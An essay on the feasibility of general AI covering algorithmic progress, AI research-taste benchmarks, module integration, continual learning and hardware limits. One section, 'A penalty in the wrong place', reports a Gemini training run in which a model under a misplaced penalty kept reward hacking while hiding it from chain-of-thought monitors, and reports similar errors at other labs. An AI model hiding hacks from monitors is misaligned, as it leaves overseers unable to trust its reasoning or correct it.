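Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training computation and b reflects the quality of its methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to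 reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

That figure is rough because it depends on how only twelve Llama models improved with size. Across the three families, the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws the trend differently and estimates 16 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho, who led the work on the sixfold estimate, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and estimated about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

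The results show no sign of a slowdown either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration is less certain than it sounds, because the test that Ho and colleagues used to detect such changes gives a false alarm 38% of the time on simulated data. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete also show an acceleration in 2024, though a smaller one.

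None of this quite refutes Allen and Greaves, because progress can stay fast despite the brake they describe if research effort grows quickly enough. Economists have found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For AI software, Epoch AI reports that estimates of the return on research effort are uncertain but cluster around 1. A return of exactly 1 means that doubling the total effort to date doubles the software's efficiency, so a team of fixed size that took one year to double efficiency would need another two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. The brake is probably real, but effort, including spending on computation, has so far grown quickly enough to keep progress fast.

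### A few discoveries did most of the work

Gundlach and colleagues found that progress came mostly from two inventions rather than the steady stream that the rates above might suggest. They compared Transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They estimate that, at the scale of leading models in 2023, methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally, the first two make up 88% of the gain.

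Both gains grow with scale. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation in the smallest comparison and about 1/77 at 2017 scale. A developer who invented nothing after 2017 and only trained larger Transformers would therefore seem to make rapid "algorithmic progress" compared with LSTMs, but none compared with earlier Transformers.

This part of the estimate is a bold extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million weights and Gundlach and colleagues project the trends across several orders of magnitude of computation. They also left out reasoning training, which came later. Ho doubts that scale explains everything, since models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

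*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a case that needs no extrapolation. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. With a program called nanochat, matching it now costs $73, roughly 600 times less. One plausible breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips. On this view, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer. That would fit the theory that people who start working on a kind of system quickly get close to the best that the available data and hardware allow.

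This is mostly encouraging for the design search. Engineers did not have to get thousands of choices right, because one architecture and one correction to the training recipe delivered most of the measured gain. But rare discoveries are hard to count on, and if the best ideas show their value only at large scale, small trials will miss some of them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some useful design makes small models worse, so an engineer who relied on small trials would reject it.

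### Handing the search to AI

So far, people have chosen most of these experiments. If models can choose them well, a company can put more effort into the search without hiring more experts. Researchers call this skill at choosing experiments "taste", and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding ability.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them. The model under test proposed each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. The first model then proposed the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same time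 limits and coding assistant. The standard for each problem was the best human attempt.

The main measure is a multiplier, calculated by dividing the computation an expert needs to reach a score by the computation the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had one of 0.03. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

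They also described 1,173 experiments to various models and asked them to predict the scores. Better predictions would shrink the search, and a forecaster that predicted every score perfectly, apart from random noise, would never have to run an experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, that the next score will equal the last, and the best accuracy that noise allows.

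The models' final results have improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Unlike the best human experts, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was real. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and found none with a truly new component. It found none among the human solutions either, so the projects' 40-hour length may explain the result as much as the models' limitations do.

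The problems were also tidier than real research. Each came with a quick, reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. A benchmark from Anthropic comes closer to testing that skill by having models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Such judgments are harder to score, because other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77% of the time.

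So models can already take over much of the routine search, but there is no evidence yet that they can find the next Transformer. They would also need computers to test it on. A multiplier of 2.3 cuts 40 hours of experiments to about 17, and those 17 hours still require computation. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and researchers need a large run to find out which ones. Ho expects a shortage of chips to hold back automated researchers mainly because much of the measured progress may have come from training a few designs, such as the Transformer, with ever more computation. More research effort would not replace that growth in computation.

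In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. They would also have to share the available chips and wait for one experiment to finish before starting another that depends on its result.

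## Do the parts of a mind have to be designed to fit together?

Engineers who divide a mind into vision, memory, language and planning have to combine the parts, and each part may pass its own tests but still fail alongside the others. This is the integration problem, and it worries even people who accept that machines can master one skill after another.

### When repairs cause new faults

Among n modules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. Counting every possible grouping, there are 2^n subsets.

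| Modules | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Nobody could test every subset of 100 modules. Testing only the pairs would take a few thousand tests, but the clashes they reveal can be hard to fix because each repair can cause new ones. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of clashing. To repair a clash, an engineer changes one of the two modules, which gives it a new 1% chance of clashing with each module it was compatible with. With 30 modules, she starts with about four clashes, each repair causes about 0.28 new ones, and she finishes after about six repairs. With 100 modules, she starts with about 50, each repair causes nearly one more, and she needs around 2,000 repairs. Somewhere past 100 modules, repairs cause new clashes as fast as they remove old ones, and she may never finish.

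So a project could go well for years and then stall after adding a few more parts. Van Rooij and colleagues' formal claim that building a mind piece by piece is intractable depends on their disputed theorem, but this simpler argument does not.

### Parts that mostly leave each other alone

Herbert Simon, a co-creator of the General Problem Solver, offered a reply in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that most complex systems in the world are "nearly decomposable", meaning that they consist of groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and only weakly between groups. His example was a building divided into well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while temperature differences between rooms take far longer to even out. Over a few minutes, one can study a room as if the others weren't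 there.

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus will finish only about 43 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

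The same idea helps the engineer with 100 modules. If she arranges them in ten groups of ten, there are 450 pairs within groups and 45 pairs of groups. That makes 495 in all, a tenth as many as before. Changing a module now mostly affects the nine others in its group, so each repair causes about 0.08 new clashes on average, and she needs five or six repairs instead of 2,000. She could add another hundred groups without making a typical repair any riskier. The difficulty depends on how many other modules each one affects, and a good design can keep that number low.

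Brain injuries provide some evidence about whether minds divide up this way. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he could still hold a conversation, and his measured intelligence did not fall. He also got better from day to day at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Other people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. Such cases are hard to explain if everything in the mind depends closely on everything else.

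They don't show that the whole mind is modular. Jerry Fodor, who popularised the idea of mental modules, thought that it fitted perception and much of language but not general reasoning, which can draw on facts from any subject, as when a fact about pollen settles a murder case. Simon's reply also leaves engineers with the problem of finding the right divisions, even if every workable mind does divide into nearly independent parts. "Memory" and "planning" are words from everyday psychology, and a machine divided along those lines may still have many connections between its parts.

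### Minds assembled by hand

Several long projects tested this. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in Texas in 1984 because he thought AI programs failed for lack of common sense. His staff spent some 2,000 person-years writing around 30 million statements of everyday knowledge in formal logic. Sensible statements turned out to contradict each other. For instance, vampires don't exist, yet Dracula is a vampire. So the staff divided the knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", each of which had to be consistent only with itself. This is essentially Simon's remedy, but the program then had to work out which microtheories mattered to a question, which is Fodor's problem again. Lenat hoped Cyc would one day know enough to learn the rest by reading. Companies found uses for it, but it had not become a general intelligence when he died in 2023.

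Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started in the early 1980s, avoided most interfaces by having very few parts. It had one long-term memory, made of if–then rules. When no rule settled what to do next, Soar treated that as a new problem, searched for a solution and saved the result as another rule. In 1997 a Soar program with thousands of hand-written rules flew simulated aircraft in a large US military exercise. But even these few parts could interfere with each other. Some learned rules took so long to compare with the current situation that learning made the program slower. Laird's group later added separate memories for facts and events, along with other kinds of learning, which made Soar more like a collection of modules.

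Ben Goertzel put the most emphasis on integration. His OpenCog project, launched in 2008, used a shared store of knowledge to connect a probabilistic logic system, a method for evolving small programs and a scheme for allocating attention. He hoped this would produce what he called "cognitive synergy", in which one method narrows down the possibilities when another faces too many. For example, the logic system could use past experience to suggest which programs are worth evolving. Goertzel expected the benefit to appear only once the parts worked together, so a system with most of them in place might show very little of the final ability.

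That could be true, but it makes the project almost impossible to judge from outside, because a design that is nearly finished and one that will never work would give the same poor results for years. Language models have been easier to judge, since a small model's poor results predict how well a large one will do.

None of these projects produced a general intelligence, but it's hard to say how much integration was to blame, because the teams were small and many of the individual parts were weak. Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, linked weak parts to the work of integration. Discussing Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT meant to combine everything researchers knew how to do, they observed that it is hard to have the best technology in every category at once. A team that spends three years joining its vision system to its language system ends up with a vision system that is three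 years old.

The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* raises a different objection to hand assembly, arguing that designers can't foresee which pieces of knowledge a machine will need to combine because each situation is made up of a huge number of pieces. Gasoline, for example, is a fuel, a taxable item and a cause of climate change, and no list written in advance will cover every way of looking at it. The essay concludes that a machine has to learn its own parts and combine them as the situation demands.

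### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore gave a more general reason to distrust designed minds in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007). He thought a mind is probably a complex system in the strict sense that nobody can derive its overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow.

The standard example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. The only rules are that a living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and that a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Yet a pattern of five living cells, the glider, rebuilds itself one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Neither rule is about movement, and people discovered the glider by following patterns step by step. Mathematicians have since proved that no program can predict in every case whether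 a given pattern will die out.

Loosemore argued that the concepts in a mind interact, change through learning and give rise to new concepts, an arrangement that tends to produce complex behaviour. He concluded that designers can't work out which mechanisms will together produce intelligence. In his account, they choose mechanisms that look reasonable, such as giving each belief a number for its probability, and these work while people supply the concepts by hand. When the designers add powerful learning mechanisms, the system generates concepts that no longer fit the scheme. The only design we know to work is the human one, so he advised researchers to stay close to human cognition as psychologists describe it, and to test many variations to see which behave properly overall. This approach is much looser than copying a brain's wiring, but it would still rule out designing a mind from scratch.

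The first half of this argument has held up. Nobody derived the abilities of modern language models from the arithmetic inside them, and developers find out what a new model can do by testing it. But the advice to stay close to the human design doesn't follow, because engineers found a method that doesn't need the derivation. Gradient descent corrects the weights using the error in the model's overall behaviour, so nobody has to predict what a given set of weights will do. Scaling laws also lack a generally accepted derivation, but they are regular enough to plan with.

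Loosemore's argument still supports the warning that if people can't derive a system's behaviour from its mechanism, they also can't be sure what a change to the mechanism will do.

### Training the whole thing at once

In end-to-end training, a developer trains all the stages between input and output as one network, without specifying what the stages should pass to each other.

Older speech recognisers show why it helps to train the parts together. One module turned sound into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), a second matched the phonemes to words in a pronouncing dictionary, and a third picked the most likely sentence. If the first module labelled a spoken "p" as "b" and passed on only that best guess, the others had to work from the mistake. Errors build up along such a chain. If ten modules are each right 95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, the chain is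 right only about 60% of the time. In an end-to-end network, training uses errors in the final sentence to adjust every layer, including what each layer passes to the next. The early layers learn to pass on information the later ones can use, such as the fact that a sound could have been either "b" or "p".

In language models, much of the fit between parts develops in training rather than by design. Researchers who examine trained networks find groups of units that specialise, though nobody built separate modules for grammar and facts and then connected them. Some of Simon's near-independence therefore arises without planning, and an engineer doesn't have to design each of the 435 interfaces in a thirty-part mind.

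Abilities learned by a single network can still interfere with each other, because they share one set of weights and a change made for one can affect another. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it to add two. As it learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one. Later researchers called this catastrophic forgetting.

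A network with two weights can lose an old skill while learning a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained only to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on that output, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged and raises the first to 3. The network now outputs 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right output for both inputs, and training on the two examples together would have found them. The network could therefore have kept both skills, but the new example contained no information about the old one.

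The usual remedy is therefore to mix some of the old examples in with the new. Developers can also freeze most of the weights, or penalise changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. All of these methods work to some degree, but they require somebody to decide what to protect.

Engineers at Google described the wider problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015), using the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses a hundred signals to predict which advertisements people will click, and one of those signals shifts, training will change the weights it gives to the other ninety-nine. Any program that relies on the model's output will then change too, and its owners may not know why. The paper covered systems that did one narrow job.

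### A penalty in the wrong place

Google ran into a version of this problem in 2026 while developing its Gemini models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not using a trick or by using one without mentioning it.

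The figures come from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the misplaced penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

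Other developers have made the same mistake. Anthropic exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) to the scoring system and did not notice for a long time, so the error affected three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI did something similar in some of its runs, but found evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

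This is the modern form of the integration problem. The penalty and the model's candour were connected because one training process shaped both, not because anyone designed the connection, and a small mistake was enough to activate it. The system still worked, and models with these faults have shipped and sold well. But the faults make it harder for people to check what a model is doing. Sceptics about feasibility don't usually have this problem in mind, but it matters a good deal for whether anyone should rely on the model.

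### The same model, connected differently

GPT-6 Astra was tested on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Because the model was the same both times, its scores are a cleaner test of how much the connections between parts matter. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. An adapter for OpenAI's models preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next and condensed long histories, and with this adapter it scored 99.9%.

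These are the best scores at any setting. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move, and the gap between harnesses was much larger at the lower settings. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. On the games it solved both ways, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens. Astra had apparently been spending much of its effort in the standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done.

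The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the software. That is a fair complaint about marketing, and ARC Prize itself thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only stops the model from losing its earlier reasoning. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading system scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, so most of the improvement to 62.7% must have come from better models. It is good news for engineers that fixing one connection could add the remaining 37 points.

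In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own modules. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Within the limits of these games, this is close to what The Gradient's essay called for. No one had to predict that a patrol module would be needed.

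Robots pose a harder integration problem because they have to act in real time. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms because they couldn't get the fingers to grip.

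Anthropic's tests found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. This division of labour looks like Simon's building, because balance needs corrections many times a second, a plan changes every few seconds or minutes, and the two need to exchange only a little information. People are arranged somewhat like this too, and decide where to walk without thinking about how to move their ankles.

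Better connections again helped without a better model. In an experiment with real robot arms, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it set speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, typically in 4 minutes, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the reductions in cost and time are hard to attribute to chance.

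Gripping an object may require combining general knowledge with precise movement. Washing-up needs both at once, because how to hold a plate depends on knowing that it is wet and breakable. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that, on a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra did well where it needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly where it needed precise movement. The best specialised robot models had the opposite profile. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. Roboticists interviewed in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* disagree about whether one large model will eventually do both jobs. At the moment, Astra stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

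The combined abilities of separate systems can also be mistaken for those of a single system. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal OpenAI model generated the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, while Astra helped to formalise and check it. A company that has separate systems with different abilities still has to get them to work together.

### Learning that lasts

Memory is the ability people most often say is missing. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, so whatever it works out in one session is lost afterward unless other software saves it.

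Software can do a form of learning on the job by writing notes, with no change to its weights. In the humanoid test, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced rooms with new layouts and lighting. But an assistant that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes a day would have 730,000 after a year, and would have to reread them all or guess which ones matter. Many skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words.

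The alternative is to keep training the weights, which takes little computation. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 100 billion weights on 100,000 tokens from a day's work takes 6 × 10^16 FLOP, or about a minute on one chip running at 10^15 FLOPS. Mixing in ten old tokens for every new one to prevent forgetting raises this to about eleven minutes. It is harder to make sure that the model learns the right things and keeps what it already knew.

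Researchers have made progress on the forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a small language model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which it used for any one input. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught the same facts by adjusting all the weights and 71% when they used a popular method that trains a small add-on. Updating memory this way makes the parts of a network nearly independent. But an 11% loss from one batch of facts would still be intolerable if it happened every week.

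Lasting memory is therefore the best candidate for a missing part. Engineers can't supply it with a better adapter, and nobody has yet shown a deployed model that picks up new skills for months, as a new employee does, while keeping its old ones. The ingredients exist, though. Training already puts more lasting knowledge into weights than any person could hold, but it is hard to add knowledge a little at a time without damaging what the model already knows. Molaison's case also suggests that a mind can lack this ability and keep most of the others, although he needed care for the rest of his life.

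Developers would have a reason to hold back even if a method worked perfectly. They now release the same weights they tested. If each customer's copy learned something different every day, those tests would no longer apply, and after the Gemini run nobody could assume that a small lesson would have only small effects. Today's models are forgetful partly because developers are being cautious, and that will probably last until checking a changed model takes much less work.

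## Can silicon hardware supply the computing, memory and power?

A brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb, while AI companies build data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Some sceptics conclude from this difference that silicon is the wrong material for general intelligence.

### One brain and one chip

Comparing silicon hardware with the brain requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modeling each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs the equivalent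 of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS.

The main uncertainty is how much biological detail matters. Researchers can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, so 100 FLOP per signal could be more than enough or far too little. Scaling one very detailed model of single neurons up to the whole brain would give about 10^21 FLOPS.

Carlsmith's other methods give a rough check. An image-recognition network needs about 10^10 FLOPS to classify ten pictures a second, roughly a person's pace. If this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and matching people fully would need 100 times as much computation, the whole brain comes to 10^15 or 10^16 FLOPS. Carlsmith calls these two assumptions "very made-up". Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits an ideal 20-watt computer to about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOPS. He thinks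 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from his count of signals and adjusts it modestly downwards.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 FLOPS on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. The table shows what it would take to supply the computing in each estimate with B200s running at full speed, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

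| Computation needed | B200 chips | Power | Compared with the brain's 20 watts | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOPS | 0.004 | 4 watts | 0.2 times | 0.04 cents |
| 10^15 FLOPS | 0.4 | 440 watts | 22 times | 4 cents |
| 10^17 FLOPS | 44 | 44 kilowatts | 2,200 times | $4.40 |
| 10^21 FLOPS | 440,000 | 440 megawatts | 22 million times | $44,000 |

Nobody knows how the brain's efficiency compares with the chip's. At the lowest estimate of the brain's output, the chip already does more computing per watt. Real programs run well below the chip's full speed, so the same computing takes several times more power. At 20% of full speed, the electricity for 10^15 FLOPS would cost about 22 cents an hour, far less than most people's wages. For 10^17 FLOPS it would cost about $22 an hour, which is more than most people earn.

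The brain has a clearer lead in memory. If each synapse stores one byte, which is a guess, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so matching the brain would take roughly 500 to 5,000 of them. But a machine may not need that much memory. Kimi K2, a capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, or one for every hundred synapses if the brain has 100 trillion, the lower estimate.

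A chip can match the brain's FLOPS without matching its abilities. A B200 performs as many operations when running a network with random weights as when running a good model, but the random network produces gibberish. Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used the date when hardware would match the brain as a guide to when AI would, but Carlsmith points out that somebody still has to create the software. For neural networks, that means training, which requires running the system many times. A brain doing 10^15 FLOPS performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, and some models in 2026 took more than that to train.

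The estimate isn't a minimum either. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in a bridge. If there are 100,000, then 100,000 are enough for a bridge across that river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Moving data

FLOPS also leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data. A B200 reads up to 8 terabytes a second from its memory, and it could do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip reads every two-byte weight for each token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is only one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which the chip needs 17.5 milliseconds to read. The model can therefore write at most 57 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit.

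Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In theory, with about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. Real systems fall short of this because the chip must also fetch separate data for each conversation. Moving data also uses more energy than arithmetic. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that reading a 32-bit number from main memory took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers.

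Models too large for one chip run on a group of chips with very fast links between them. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argues that the memory of such a group limits how large a model a company can sensibly offer. The smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips has 256 chips and 50 terabytes of memory. He expected large numbers of these chips to allow models with tens of trillions of weights around the end of 2026, ten times the size of those in use when he wrote. Nvidia's 150-terabyte system is due in 2027, but he doubts that enough of them will exist before late 2028.

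### Many chips working as one

The brain also packs its computing into a much smaller space. In an old forum comment, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that people will never build anything as dense in silicon because it would overheat, and because stacking memory in many layers ruins too many chips. This limit matters less for a data centre, which can spread its chips out, but the results then have to travel farther.

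Communication delays between chips matter most in training. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. Within a step, the network's layers also have to run in order, and chips that share a layer have to swap results before they start on the next. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but every exchange still takes a few microseconds, so there is a minimum time for each step.

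In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that for a three-month training run, moving data starts to waste much of the hardware above about 10^28 FLOP, and that a run above about 10^31 FLOP is infeasible.

To estimate such a ceiling, suppose a network has 100 layers, each needing two 10-microsecond exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each step then takes at least 4 milliseconds, so three months allows about 2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 8 × 10^15 tokens. The Chinchilla results suggest roughly 20 tokens per weight, which gives 4 × 10^14 weights and a training compute (6ND) of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that larger steps, or networks with fewer and wider layers, would raise the ceiling a lot if such networks train well.

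Electricity would run out long before this. A hundred thousand B200s at 20% of full speed perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. A company would need nearly three million of them and almost 3 gigawatts to reach 10^28 FLOP in that time, and about 3 terawatts to reach 10^31, which is most of what the world's power stations produce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought in 2024 that companies might reach the lower barrier within three years. That now looks too soon, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

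Faults also often interrupt training runs that use many chips. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on a hundred thousand chips would stop every half hour, and one on a million chips every three minutes. Engineers save the weights at intervals, so a fault destroys only the work since the last save. If each save takes ten seconds, the best schedule wastes about 10% of the time with a hundred thousand chips and 33% with a million, plus the time needed to restart. Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time. Faults make large runs more expensive, but spare chips and faster saving reduce the loss.

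More efficient chips would ease several of these problems. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, graphics chips have doubled in speed about every two years, mainly because of smaller transistors and more cores. But *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* cites a warning in the chip industry's roadmap that transistors have a minimum useful size, which better manufacturing tools would not change. Each operation also needs a minimum amount of energy, because random heat would flip a switch that used too little. Anson Ho, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could at best become about two hundred times as efficient as they were then. The B200 has achieved less than a twofold gain since, measured at 16-bit precision. The remaining gains would be enough to match the brain's efficiency if the brain does 10^15 FLOPS, but not if it does 10^17.

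### Dettmers and Fu

Dettmers, who now works at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods that let models run in less memory, combined several of these limits in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. "Computation is physical," Dettmers wrote, and he accused people who expect AGI soon of treating it as a pure idea. He made four main claims about hardware and scaling:

- **Memory can't keep up.** Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make memory cheaper. A large memory is also slower than a small one, because much of it lies farther from the arithmetic. A company could easily make a chip with 10^19 FLOPS, but could not feed it data fast enough to use them.
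- **Chips have stopped improving.** Performance for the money peaked around 2018. Later gains came from one-off changes, such as moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and these have run out. Better connections between chips would help only until 2026 or 2027.
- **Progress gets more expensive.** Each equal improvement in a model takes exponentially more resources. Chips used to improve exponentially as well, which kept costs manageable. Without that help, he expected one or two more years of scaling.
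- **A new design won't help.** The Transformer is already close to the best that physics allows.

He also argued that true AGI would have to do physical work, and that the data needed to train robots cost too much to collect.

Dan Fu, who leads low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepted that the limits are real but thought the industry was far from reaching them. Leading training runs used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often used less than 10%. He expected better software and training with 4-bit numbers to recover much of the rest.

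This is a good answer to the claim that the limit is near, but it doesn't show that there is no limit. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain that couldn't be repeated. Dettmers also says that chips are idle partly because they are waiting for data, so better software can't recover all of the lost capacity.

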